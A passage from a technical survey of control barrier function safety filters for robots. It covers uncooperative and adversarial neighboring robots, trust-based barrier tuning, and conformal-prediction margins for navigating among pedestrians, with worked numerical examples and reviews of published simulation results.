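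The robots approach their chargers without the filter, because the charging stations are so close together that the filter would push robots away from them. The filter is active while the robots drive to and from the charging area, and it can cause deadlocks during those drives. If a robot stops making progress, the server temporarily gives it a random destination, then restores the original one.

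The central filter also fails if the tracking system or the wireless network does. Each GTernal robot therefore carries a backup filter that uses seven distance sensors with a range of up to 1.2 m. Each sensor covers 25°, so together they cover at most 175° of the robot's surroundings. In one test, four robots crossed the arena without hitting three obstacles that the tracking system couldn't detect. In another, three robots started on a circle and each crossed to the opposite side without a collision.

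The backup filter treats obstacles as stationary. If two robots use it, each can approach the other at the full allowed closing speed, so the gap between them may shrink twice as fast as intended. Reducing κ corrects this only if both robots run the filter, and a moving robot without it can still hit one that has it.

The Robotarium team maintains Python and MATLAB simulators for the GTernal, and both include barrier certificates that users can build into their code. The Python documentation also lists the libraries that submitted code may use. Neither simulator's documentation states when users may now run code without the server's filter.

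## Neighbors that do not cooperate

At the Robotarium, one operator can run the same filter on every robot, whatever code the users upload. Robots outside a laboratory share their space with machines that someone else controls. Some may follow different rules, some may be broken, and one may be trying to cause a collision.

### Three types of neighbor

Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, sort neighbors into three types. A cooperative agent gives priority to safety. An uncooperative agent puts its own task first and disregards safety, but doesn't try to collide. An adversarial agent does try. The formal definitions use the neighbor's contribution to dh/dt, which is the part that comes from the neighbor's own motion:

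- A neighbor is cooperative if, given the robot's motion, it always chooses commands that keep dh/dt ≥ −γh for some positive γ.
- It is uncooperative if its motion depends only on its own state and not on the robot's.
- It is adversarial if its contribution to dh/dt is never positive, wherever the two are.

These definitions don't mention intent, so they also cover faults. A robot that coasts in a straight line after its brakes fail is uncooperative. A robot that steers toward others because of a sensor fault is adversarial. A robot that has broken down and stands still meets two definitions, because its motion doesn't depend on the other robots and its contribution is always zero.

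A healthy robot crowded by a third one is harder to classify. Suppose three velocity-controlled robots stand in a row and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. The right robot drives toward the middle one at 0.5 m/s, and the middle one retreats to the left at the same speed. The left robot is 0.8 m from the middle one and uses γ = 1, so it allows a closing speed of 0.244 m/s. The middle robot approaches about twice as fast, so the left robot has to back away. With γ = 2.1, the left robot would have classified the same motion as cooperative. Parwana and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore rate neighbors on a continuous scale instead of assigning each one a type.

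In a later paper, Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, keep only two types and judge them moment by moment. A neighbor is cooperative while its contribution to dh/dt is zero or positive, and noncooperative while it is negative. They state that these labels don't classify intentions. The two schemes disagree about some ordinary cases:

| Neighbor | 2022 definitions | 2023 definitions |
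|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Uncooperative and adversarial | Cooperative |
| Coasts toward the robot without brakes | Uncooperative | Noncooperative |
| Always steers toward the robot because of a fault | Adversarial | Noncooperative |
| Retreats toward the robot from a third one | Depends on the robot's γ | Noncooperative |

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021) use "non-cooperative" in yet another sense. They give each robot a "non-cooperative" barrier derived for obstacles that never move. They tested it in simulation with two patrol robots and three fixed obstacles inside a square wall. A method described as handling non-cooperative agents may therefore not handle moving ones.

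### How the shared guarantee fails

At the minimum distance, a velocity-controlled robot with half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision satisfies its own constraint by standing still. A neighbor that keeps driving toward it at 0.3 m/s, as in the Robotarium example, then hits it.

The robot begins to back away once h is negative, but too slowly. At 0.45 m, the pair must separate at 0.053 m/s, and the robot's share is half of that, 0.026 m/s. Its retreat would match the neighbor's 0.3 m/s only when their centers were 0.18 m apart, and by then most robots of this size would have collided.

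*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure in general terms. Splitting a constraint works only if every party satisfies its part, and a designer can't prescribe the commands of a pedestrian or a human driver. In the paper's method, the controllable robots compensate for the uncontrollable agents. Each robot estimates the states it can't observe, calculates the barrier value from these estimates, and subtracts a correction that it keeps adjusting. The correction ensures that any command satisfying the estimated constraint also satisfies the true one.

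Peng and colleagues assume that the controllable robots form a connected network and that at least one of them can observe each uncontrollable agent. Every controllable robot must also know the formula for h and its current value. For collision avoidance, a robot could get that value by measuring a distance. The method gives the robots the information they need to compensate, but it does not establish whether they can brake hard enough.

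### One meter to spare

Under the braking barrier, the highest safe closing speed depends heavily on what the neighbor does. Suppose a robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, its neighbor can manage 1 m/s², and they are s = 1 m farther apart than the minimum distance. The highest safe closing speed is √(2as), where a is the rate at which the closing speed falls while the robot brakes fully.

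If the neighbor also brakes fully, a is 2 + 1 = 3 m/s² and the limit is 2.45 m/s. If the neighbor holds its velocity, a is 2 m/s² and the limit is 2.0 m/s. Wang and colleagues use the first form for teammates and the second for moving obstacles. If the neighbor accelerates toward the robot as hard as it can, it cancels half of the robot's braking, so a is 1 m/s² and the limit is 1.41 m/s.

| Robot's limit / neighbor's limit (m/s²) | Neighbor brakes (m/s) | Neighbor holds its velocity (m/s) | Neighbor accelerates toward the robot (m/s) |
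|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 / 2 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 / 2 | 2.45 | 1.41 | No safe speed |

If both robots have the same acceleration limit, the neighbor can cancel all of the robot's braking, so any closing speed above zero eventually uses up the spare distance. If the neighbor's limit is higher, the robot isn't safe even when both start from rest. In the last row, the neighbor closes the 1 m gap in 1.41 seconds while the robot accelerates away as hard as it can.

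The calculation leaves out top speeds, but a limit on the neighbor's speed can help the robot. Suppose both acceleration limits are 2 m/s², and the neighbor starts from rest and can't exceed 1 m/s. The neighbor stops gaining speed after half a second, which raises the highest safe closing speed from zero to 1.24 m/s. But the robot must have open floor behind it and be able to retreat at 1 m/s or more for as long as the chase lasts.

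A robot with a lower top speed than its pursuer can only delay the collision. If it retreats at 0.2 m/s and the pursuer follows at 0.3 m/s, 1 m of spare distance lasts ten seconds.

A robot caught between two pursuers on a line can be trapped even if it can accelerate harder than either of them. Suppose the robot's limit is 2 m/s², each pursuer's is 1 m/s², and the robot can't safely let its closing speed with either pursuer rise. The left pursuer can then force it to accelerate to the right at 1 m/s² or more, and the right pursuer can force it to accelerate to the left by as much. No command does both, so changing the barrier function or the responsibility shares doesn't help. In a plane the robot may be able to escape sideways, unless more pursuers or a wall block the way.

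### Planning for the worst command

Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, build the hostile case into the barrier condition. They divide the team into normal and adversarial robots. An adversary always applies the command, within its actuator limits, that lowers h the fastest. With h positive in the safe set, the normal robots must choose commands for which

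(sum of normal robots' contributions) + (sum of adversaries' lowest possible contributions) ≥ −κ(h) + η

Each contribution is again a robot's part of dh/dt. A small linear program finds each adversary's lowest possible contribution. Since no allowed command can give a lower one, the guarantee covers everything an adversary could do within its limits, including standing still or moving away. The normal robots therefore don't have to predict an adversary's behavior, but they need to know how fast it can move or accelerate.

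For two velocity-controlled robots 1.0 m apart, with κ(h) = h and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the pair may close at up to 0.375 m/s. If one is an adversary with a top speed of 0.3 m/s, the other may approach at no more than 0.075 m/s. Below 0.88 m, the other robot must back away, even if the adversary is stationary.

The margin η is the most that the condition can worsen between two updates, plus an allowance for disturbances such as wind. With an η of 0.1 m²/s, the robot in the example would start to back away at 0.96 m.

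Usevitch and Panagou also allow each robot to have its own clock, with small random timing errors. A normal robot broadcasts each new command, and each robot checks the condition using the latest commands from the others. This works because the last robot to update has checked everyone's current command. But if two robots update at the same instant, each checks the other's old command. If both old commands contribute strongly to avoiding a collision, both robots may switch to weaker ones, which together may not satisfy the condition. The published proof doesn't cover this case.

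When no command satisfies the condition, the normal robots apply the one that raises h the most or lowers it the least, which always exists. Usevitch and Panagou prove that this keeps the system safe if the normal robots' best effect on h outweighs the adversaries' worst effect by a sufficient margin everywhere near the edge of the safe set. They give two examples in which no command can keep a velocity-controlled robot safe, one where adversaries surround it and one where they pin it against an obstacle. They leave open how to find the starting states from which safe commands will always exist.

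The researchers ran two simulations, both with adversaries weaker than the robots they chased. In the first, five wheeled robots were supposed to follow a moving formation past obstacles, but two of them pursued the nearest normal robot instead. These adversaries had half the top speed and turning rate of the others. The normal robots kept their safety distances throughout. When the researchers reran the simulation with η, the margin for sampling and disturbances, set to zero, the team violated its safety constraint for a time, so the margin was necessary.

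The second simulation had eight robots commanded by acceleration in three dimensions, with ten spherical obstacles. Four of the robots were adversaries, each with a target, and at least two chased the same robot. The adversaries' acceleration and speed limits were three quarters of the normal robots'. Again there were no violations. These results fit the braking calculation, in which a stronger robot has some room to maneuver. They don't show what would happen against equally strong adversaries.

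Usevitch and Panagou assume that the normal robots already know which of their neighbors are adversaries. If they mistake an adversary for a normal robot, they rely on the command it broadcasts, even though it could broadcast a braking command and then accelerate.

### When safety is a matrix

*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, published in March 2026, extends the worst-case condition to barriers whose value is a symmetric matrix instead of a number. The state is safe if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For example, a robot's barrier values for two neighbors can be placed on the diagonal of a matrix, which then has a negative eigenvalue whenever either value is negative. Matrix barriers can also express requirements such as "at least two of these five constraints must hold", which are awkward to write with a single smooth function.

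The new condition adds a margin to every eigenvalue to cover the time between updates, and assumes the adversaries apply their worst commands. The paper is purely theoretical, with no simulations.

A single worst command doesn't always exist when h is a matrix, although the published definition assumes it does. When h is a single number, one command lowers it the fastest. But two matrices can't always be ranked, since one may have the smaller first entry and the other the smaller second entry. Suppose an adversary stands between two normal robots, and the matrix contains its barrier value with each. Driving left endangers one robot and driving right endangers the other, so neither command is worst for the whole matrix.

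If the adversary's set of allowed commands is flat-sided, a designer can close this gap by requiring the condition to hold at each corner of the set. The condition then holds for every other allowed command too, because each is a weighted average of the corners. But the robots must satisfy more constraints at once, so it is more likely that no command satisfies them all.

### Detecting an adversary

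Parwana and Panagou describe an earlier method by Mustafa and Panagou for detecting malicious agents. The method predicts what would happen if the robot acted only to maintain the barrier condition and its neighbor acted only to violate it, then checks that prediction for collisions. Parwana and Panagou consider the method conservative because it relies on worst-case bounds.

This kind of test measures what a neighbor could do from its present position. In the braking example, a neighbor closing at 1.5 m/s with 1 m to spare would fail, even if it was cooperative and about to brake, because the limit against a hostile neighbor is 1.41 m/s.

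Watching for hostile behavior would avoid such false alarms, but the robot needs time to notice it. Suppose the neighbor starts accelerating toward the robot, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to recognize this and begin braking. Meanwhile, the gap shrinks and the closing speed rises by 0.2 m/s. With 1 m to spare, this delay lowers the highest safe closing speed from 1.41 to 1.04 m/s. A robot that closes at the cooperative limit of 2.45 m/s while waiting for evidence is therefore moving too fast at that distance to avoid a collision if the neighbor proves hostile.

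In the certificates for mixed teams, Wang and colleagues let a robot estimate its neighbor's acceleration limit from the accelerations it observes. In their model, a neighbor that has accelerated at 1 m/s² can also brake at that rate, but its past acceleration does not show that it will.

### Trust that changes the barrier

Parwana and colleagues have each robot keep a separate γ for every neighbor and adjust it according to how that neighbor behaves, rather than classify the neighbor as cooperative or not. A larger γ allows a faster approach.

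Because the neighbor may not help avoid a collision, the robot enforces the whole barrier condition itself. It predicts the neighbor's motion from recent observations and allows for the worst motion within the prediction's error. In the simulations, the robots assumed that a neighbor's velocity would change by at most 10% in each 0.05-second time step. If a neighbor approaches at 0.1 m/s, the robot therefore allows for 0.11 m/s. At a distance of 1.0 m with γ = 1, the robot may then approach at up to 0.265 m/s. If it had to allow for a top speed of 0.3 m/s, it could approach at only 0.075 m/s. The prediction therefore gives the robot much of its freedom to move, even without trust.

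The trust score combines two numbers between 0 and 1. The margin score m measures how easy the neighbor makes it to satisfy the barrier condition. To compute it, the robot first works out how much its own motion could help satisfy that condition while meeting its constraints toward all the other neighbors. It then finds the worst motion by this neighbor for which it could still satisfy the condition. The farther inside that limit the neighbor's actual motion is, the higher the score.

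The direction score g compares the neighbor's heading with the direction the robot expects it to take. The score is higher if the neighbor has turned away from its expected path in the safer direction. A robot that doesn't know where its neighbor is going can start by assuming the neighbor is heading straight at it. Trust then rises if the neighbor does something else.

With a desired minimum margin m₀, the trust score is

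trust = (m − m₀)·g if m ≥ m₀

trust = (m − m₀)·(1 − g) if m < m₀

For example, if m₀ is 0.5, a neighbor that leaves plenty of room and turns aside might have m = 0.8 and g = 0.9, for a trust score of 0.27. One that rushes straight at the robot might have m = 0.2 and g = 0.3, for a score of −0.21. γ rises when trust is positive and falls when it is negative.

In the 2022 simulation, an adversary chased one of three wheeled robots while two uncooperative ones drove across their paths. None of the three knew what type any other robot was. With trust, all three reached their goals close to their intended paths. With a fixed γ of 0.8, they strayed far off course and failed to arrive. (The paper gives m₀ as 1.0, which can't be right, because the margin score it uses is always below 1 and no neighbor could ever have gained positive trust.)

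The 2023 paper repeats this scenario with a stronger comparison. With γ fixed at 0.8, a QP eventually had no solution. Parwana and Panagou then fixed γ at 2.0 for true teammates and 0.8 for everyone else, which relied on information the trust-based robots didn't have. The robots still turned too far away from the others and missed their goals. Neither paper reports a series of random trials, so the simulations don't give a failure rate.

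### Earning trust and exploiting it

One simulated adversary gained trust by accident because its controller slowed it down as it approached its target, which made it easier to evade. The robot's trust in it became positive, and γ rose for a while. This adversary didn't take advantage of the change, but a better one could slow down on purpose, wait for γ to rise and then charge.

The robot would also be slow to reduce its trust in the neighbor. The score depends only on the neighbor's current behavior, but γ accumulates the effect of past scores and changes at a limited rate. If γ had risen to 5 and could fall by at most 1 per second, it would take more than four seconds to return to 0.8.

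Three bounds still protect the robot. The first comes from the barrier condition, which prevents h from decreasing at the edge of the safe set for any γ. Trust changes how quickly the robot approaches the minimum distance, but not the distance itself. A velocity-controlled robot that is at least as fast as its neighbor and has room to retreat can maintain that distance for any γ.

A larger γ lets a robot get closer to its neighbor, which leaves less time before a faster neighbor can break the minimum distance. Suppose a robot starts 1.0 m from a parked neighbor and approaches as fast as the condition allows. After one second it is 0.73 m away with γ = 1, and 0.505 m away with γ = 5. The neighbor then drives at the robot, 0.1 m/s faster than the robot can retreat. It breaks the minimum distance of 0.5 m after 2.3 seconds with γ = 1 and after 0.05 seconds with γ = 5.

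The limit on how fast a neighbor's velocity can change gives further protection only if the neighbor stays within it. The 10% rule in the 2022 simulation fails for a neighbor at rest. Because 10% of zero is zero, the robot would predict that a parked neighbor never moves. The 2023 paper uses a fixed bound on the change per time step, which avoids this problem. Both papers also assume that the robot observes the others' states perfectly.

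Finally, the robot's own actuators must be able to deliver the required command. The safety theorem in the 2022 paper assumes unlimited commands. Parwana and colleagues prove that, with several neighbors, the QP keeps a solution as long as no γ falls too fast. Sometimes γ must rise, even when distrust would lower it. When adversaries surround a robot and leave it no escape, it has to keep raising γ until h reaches zero and a collision is unavoidable. The 2023 paper accounts for actuator limits, but its conditions cover only the present moment or one time step ahead.

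Misplaced trust does more damage when robots have inertia. Suppose a robot trusts its neighbor to brake and closes at 2.45 m/s when they are 1 m beyond the minimum distance. If the neighbor instead accelerates toward it at 1 m/s² while the robot brakes at 2 m/s², they reach the minimum distance after 0.45 seconds, still closing at 2.0 m/s. A designer can prevent this by basing h on the difference between the two acceleration limits and letting trust change only γ. The closing speed at 1 m beyond the minimum distance then never exceeds 1.41 m/s, however much the robot trusts its neighbor. A neighbor that exploits this trust can at most bring the robot to the edge of the hostile-case safe set sooner.

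### The cost of caution

That protection restricts robots more than necessary if most neighbors are harmless. In the braking example, allowing for a hostile neighbor lowers the permitted closing speed by 42%. Two identical robots cannot approach each other at all unless their top speeds are limited. The velocity-controlled robot that backs away from a parked neighbor at 0.88 m, instead of stopping at 0.5 m, keeps three times as much floor clear. In a crowd where every robot allows for worst-case behavior, robots can freeze, as most did in the simulations by Kim and colleagues.

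The designer has to weigh this against the consequences of a collision. Suppose caution adds two seconds to each encounter, and a collision puts a robot out of service for a day. If bad encounters happen at random, trusting every neighbor saves time as long as fewer than about one encounter in 43,000 ends in a collision. If a collision could injure someone, the acceptable rate would be far lower.

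This calculation works for faults, which don't depend on the robot's policy, but not for adversaries, because an attacker who learns that the robots trust everyone has more reason to attack. Past attacks may also have been rare because of the caution that the designer is thinking of removing.

A sensible design therefore makes different assumptions about different neighbors. For teammates whose filters the operator controls, the main risk is a breakdown. Assuming that a teammate will hold its velocity instead of braking protects against brake failure and lowers the limit in the example only modestly, from 2.45 to 2.0 m/s. It doesn't cover a stuck throttle, which looks just like an attack. For unknown machines, the hostile-case limit is the only one of the three that holds whatever they do, and the robot can safely adjust its behavior within that limit according to how much it trusts them.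 Where unknown machines may be stronger or more numerous, the robot has no such limit, and the operator has to keep them out by other means, such as a fence.

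## Robots moving among people

A robot in a hospital corridor has to share the floor with people, who can't be fenced out like unknown machines in a warehouse. A safety filter can't constrain how people move. Their acceleration limits aren't specified, and someone walking straight ahead may stop or turn within a stride. People also respond to the robot, so their next move depends partly on what the robot does.

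### Three models of a person

The barrier condition for a robot and a person contains the person's motion, so the designer has to assume something about it. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot is 3 m from a person who is walking toward it at 1 m/s. With a minimum distance of 0.8 m and κ(h) = h, the pair may close at up to 1.39 m/s. The robot's part of this depends on the model:

- A moving obstacle keeps its present velocity. The person uses up 1 m/s of the limit, so the robot may approach at 0.39 m/s.
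- A worst-case mover does whatever is most dangerous, like the adversaries described earlier. If the person could run at the robot at 2 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.61 m/s.
- A partner gives way. If the person takes half of the duty to avoid, the robot may approach at 0.70 m/s.

The partner model gives the robot the most freedom, but it fails if the person keeps walking. The two then approach each other at 1.70 m/s, well above the limit.

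Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, simulated five pedestrians who avoided each other but never the robot. They ran 120 trials with each of several controllers. ORCA, a velocity-obstacle method in which every agent is supposed to do part of the avoiding, collided in 58.3% of trials. A barrier filter with no allowance for uncertainty collided in 30.0% and succeeded in 45.0%. A worst-case version of the filter had no collisions but succeeded in only 26.7%, because its QP had no solution at some point in each of the remaining trials.

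ORCA did far better when the simulated people cooperated. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a robot using ORCA reached its goal without a collision in 99 of 100 trials among ten pedestrians who also followed ORCA. The two simulations differ in other ways too, but testing a controller among people who make room for it can hide how much it depends on them doing so.

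### Forecasts in the barrier constraint

For a robot at p with velocity u and a person at q, the person's forecast velocity v takes the place of the second robot's command in the distance-based barrier condition:

2(p − q)·(u − v) ≥ −κ(h)

The robot controls only u, so v enters the QP as a fixed number and the constraint stays linear. An error in v loosens or tightens the constraint. If the person in the example walks at 1.3 m/s instead of the forecast 1 m/s, the robot still approaches at 0.39 m/s, and the distance between them shrinks 0.3 m/s too fast.

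This constraint looks only at the present moment. A planner that looks a few seconds ahead needs a forecast position for each future step. Vu and Nguyen (2026), in *Safe-Ballbot*, plan this way for a robot that balances on a ball and has to lean before it can accelerate. They fit a straight line at constant speed to each obstacle's recent positions and extend it 2.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. For a round obstacle, the barrier at step k is

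D_k = (distance from the robot to the forecast position / (R + q_k))² − 1

Here R is the sum of the two radii and a small tracking margin, and q_k is a margin for the forecast error. The plan must satisfy D_{k+1} ≥ (1 − γ)D_k, the discrete-time form of the barrier condition. With the chosen γ of 0.2, D may fall by at most a fifth per step, so the robot starts to turn aside early.

If D_k is at least zero, the planned position is at least R + q_k from the obstacle's forecast position. If the forecast is also off by no more than q_k, the robot is at least R from the obstacle's true position.

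*Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) draws its barriers around the whole region that a person is predicted to reach, because a single predicted path can't represent someone who may pass on either side. The method assumes that people move rationally and purposefully and that the training data cover most patterns of motion, but a child chasing a ball could violate both assumptions.

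### Margins from past errors

The chance constraints described earlier derive a margin from a known distribution of errors, but nobody has such a distribution for pedestrians. Conformal prediction needs only a record of past errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used it in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* to plan for a simulated car at an intersection full of pedestrians.

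The designer collects n forecasts, compares each with what the person actually did, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new error with probability 1 − α, the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.40 m and R is 0.6 m, the robot must plan to stay at least 1.0 m from the forecast position.

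Huang and colleagues give the full proof, which is a counting argument. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any forecasting method. A poor method gives larger errors and therefore a larger margin, but the probability is the same.

A 99% margin would be the largest of the 99 errors, and a higher target would need more data. The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. If the errors are independent, the true coverage for a particular set of 99 typically lies within about three percentage points of 90%. The remaining 10% of errors may exceed the margin by any amount.

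Margins grow with the length of the forecast. Vu and Nguyen used 4,000 forecasts for simulated obstacles to calibrate their margins to cover 90% of the errors at each step. The margin was 1.7 cm for the current position, 18 cm one second ahead and 61 cm at 2.5 seconds. On new obstacles of the same kind, the margins covered 89% to 91% of the errors. In 30 random scenarios with obstacles crossing the robot's path, adding the margins eliminated the collisions that occurred when the planner treated the constant-velocity forecast as exact.

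The 90% applies to one obstacle at one step, so the risks add up as they did for chance constraints. Huang and colleagues allow a 5% failure rate for each person at each of five steps. With ten people, the union bound on the total risk is 250%, so their theorem guarantees nothing for the crowd as a whole. A 90% guarantee for the whole crowd over all five steps would require 99.8% for each person at each step, which takes at least 499 calibration errors and much larger margins.

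### When the robot changes the crowd

The counting argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In practice, new cases must resemble the calibration cases, so margins calibrated on a quiet afternoon may be too small at rush hour.

The robot itself can break this assumption. Suppose the designer calibrates the margins on recordings of people walking through a hall without the robot. When the robot drives through that hall, people swerve around it or stop to look, and the forecast errors are larger than they were on the recordings. Recording people around a robot helps only partly, because the new margins change how the robot moves, which changes how people respond.

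To address this, Huang and colleagues have the robot make a plan, simulate how people would react to it, calibrate the margins on those simulated reactions, and plan again. The safety theorem applies if repeating these steps leads to a plan that produces the same reactions as the one before.

In tests with ten simulated people, these margins covered a person's whole five-step path 93% of the time, compared with 85% for margins calibrated on crowds without a robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of trials with the new margins and 99% with the old ones, so better coverage did not reduce failures. The same pedestrian model generated both the calibration data and the test crowd, which favored the new method. Real people may react differently.

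The robot can also adjust the margin during operation. For example, it might add 4.5 cm each time an error exceeds the margin and subtract 0.5 cm each time one doesn't. The margin then holds steady when one error in ten exceeds it. This rule controls the average failure rate over a long run, but failures can still cluster just after the crowd changes, when the margin is too small.

Li, Guo and Li (2026) measured this effect in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. They used ellipses instead of circles because forecasts often err more in one direction than in others. When simulated pedestrians began to cross the robot's route in streams, the ellipses covered 79% to 81% of the errors on average, against a target of 90%. At one reported moment, the ellipses covered only 74% of the errors in forecasts one step ahead, and circles covered 52%. Part of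 the shortfall came from capping the margin at 1 m to keep the regions small enough to navigate around.

### The freezing robot

Without such a cap, margins can block much of a room. With R = 0.6 m and a margin of 0.61 m, each person blocks a disc of 4.6 m². Twenty people in a 12 m by 12 m area would block up to 92 of its 144 m², and a robot among them might find no path.

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. In a complex enough crowd, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless maneuvers. They argued that uncertainty in the forecasts has little to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could freeze if its planner did not model cooperation.

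Suppose a robot needs a gap of 0.8 m to pass through a row of people walking toward it down a corridor, and the gaps between them are 0.5 m. An exact forecast of where they would walk without the robot shows no way through. But people in such a row often move apart for someone coming the other way. A forecast that treats each person separately will never include the wider gap, because it opens only in response to someone approaching.

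The proposed solution relies on people to make room for the robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues developed a forecasting model in which the robot and the people cooperate to avoid each other. *Frozone* (2020) describes this line of work as requiring both the robot and the humans to adjust their trajectories.

One objection is that this shifts part of the duty to avoid collisions onto pedestrians, who never agreed to it. Robots in a team are programmed to take their shares, but a pedestrian may not have seen the robot, and someone with a cane or a stroller may be unable to step aside. As with responsibility shares fitted to driving data, a model of how readily people give way describes their habits and doesn't show that they owe the robot any room. The habit may also reinforce itself, because if people learn to dodge robots that don't yield, later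 recordings will show more dodging and models trained on them will predict more of it.

A frozen robot also burdens pedestrians, for instance when it blocks a doorway, and people routinely make room for each other. The objection therefore applies more strongly to relying on cooperation for safety than to relying on it for progress. A designer can separate the two by letting the nominal controller head for a gap that is likely to open, while the barrier constraint treats each person as a moving obstacle. In the example at 3 m, the robot would then approach at 0.39 m/s instead of 0.70 m/s. If the person doesn't give way, the robot loses time, but its safety doesn't depend on the person's cooperation. The robot may still freeze in the densest crowds, where people make room only for someone who keeps moving toward them.

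### Tests in simulated crowds

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) puts the margin in the barrier condition instead of around the person. The filter requires the predicted left side of the condition to exceed the right side by at least λ. λ is chosen so that the prediction error exceeds it by no more than a small amount α on average. A neural network then adjusts λ to the situation, so the robot keeps a larger margin when people are harder to predict.

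The filter was tested in five crowd scenarios, with 100 trials each. The simulated people came from a model trained on recorded pedestrians. With an ordinary barrier filter, the robot collided in 38.8% of trials and reached its goal in 96.4%. With the adaptive margin, it collided in 3.0% and reached its goal in 84.8%. With a fixed margin, it collided in 10.2% and reached its goal in 31.6%, both worse than with the adaptive margin.

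The rate of safety-constraint violations fell only from 81.4% to 53.2%, which seems inconsistent with a method meant to satisfy the constraint with high probability. The settings may partly explain this. To turn the average error into a failure probability of at most p, the theorem adds a further margin of at least α/p. With α = 0.01, a 99% guarantee (p = 0.01) would require an extra margin of 1. Gonzales and colleagues use p = 0.99, which adds only about 0.01 but guarantees just a 1% probability of safety.

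Wang, Kim and colleagues also adapt the margin, but they base it on whether the QP has a solution. Their constraint applies to the average of h over the worst fraction β of the predicted outcomes. The filter starts with a small, cautious β and raises it until the QP can be solved. It also enlarges the safety distance by up to 41% when the robot and a person are heading toward each other. Among the five pedestrians who never yielded, the robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials and collided in 5.8%. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result, because β may rise far enough that the theorem guarantees only a 50% probability of safety at the next step.

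*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) avoids infeasibility by separating planning from checking. Its planner treats the conformal margins as penalties, so it always produces a plan. A second program accepts the plan only if it stays outside every margin. Otherwise, the program checks a list of fallback maneuvers, such as slowing or turning while braking, and brakes if none passes. The bound on safety violations counts every moment without an approved maneuver as a possible violation, so it weakens as the crowd gets denser.

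Guo and colleagues simulated 4, 8 and 12 pedestrians in a 10 by 10 m area. They compared CoCoNav with a planner that imposed conformal margins as hard constraints. That planner rarely collided, but with eight people walking against the robot it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and most of its trials timed out. CoCoNav's collision rates are rough estimates because each setting had only ten trials. With eight people walking in random directions, the rate was 10% in the main comparison and 20% in a separate test of the same kind.

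Li and colleagues used larger samples, with 1,250 trials per setting and 20 people in each. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for entering the margins instead of using a filter to check its commands. The policy did well in crowds like those in training. They then tested it with pedestrians who crossed the route in streams, merged into a narrow space, or sped up partway through. The crossing pedestrians walked at about 1.8 m/s, compared with about 1 m/s in training.

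| Method | Simulated people | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kim and colleagues | 5, never yielding to the robot | 91.7% | 5.8% |
| Gonzales and colleagues | Crowds from a model of recorded pedestrians | 84.8% | 3.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 to 12 | 80–100% | 0–10% |
| Li and colleagues, familiar crowds | 20 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Li and colleagues, changed crowds | 20 | 75.4–84.8% | 13.3–24.3% |

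Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because the crowds and definitions of success differ. Guo and colleagues, for example, count a trial as successful if the robot reaches its goal in time, even after a collision. Only the crowd changed between the last two rows, so they are comparable. Collisions became 6 to 11 times as frequent, even though the margins kept adapting.

### Recorded and real people

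Replaying recordings of real pedestrians avoids the need to simulate how people walk. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (2026), a study of collision prediction, places four recorded pedestrians around a robot. It moves their paths to create conflicts and near misses but keeps each path's shape and timing. The pedestrians therefore can't react to the robot, or to each other in their new positions.

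A test against recorded pedestrians can show how accurate the forecasts are, how often a margin covers the errors, and whether the robot can avoid people who ignore it. It can't show whether people would make room for the robot or become harder to predict around it. The measured collision rate could be too high, because a real person might have dodged the robot, or too low, because a real person might have stepped into its path.

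Gonzales and colleagues trained their pedestrian model on recordings without robots, so the simulated people respond to the robot, at best, as they would to another pedestrian.

Tests with real people are usually small. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the path of a robot that used a learned barrier, and the robot avoided them in all ten trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 26%. The barrier value became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed, possibly because the wheels slipped or the sensor data arrived late. The barrier had been trained with radii 5 cm larger than the real ones, so these slightly negative values did not mean contact.

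Li et al. and Guo et al. also demonstrated their methods on physical robots but didn't report collision rates. Trautman et al. had earlier completed 488 runs in dense human crowds, a much larger sample than ten staged crossings. But they studied cooperative planning, so their results don't provide a failure rate for barrier filters or conformal margins.

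## Right-of-way rules for vehicles and vessels

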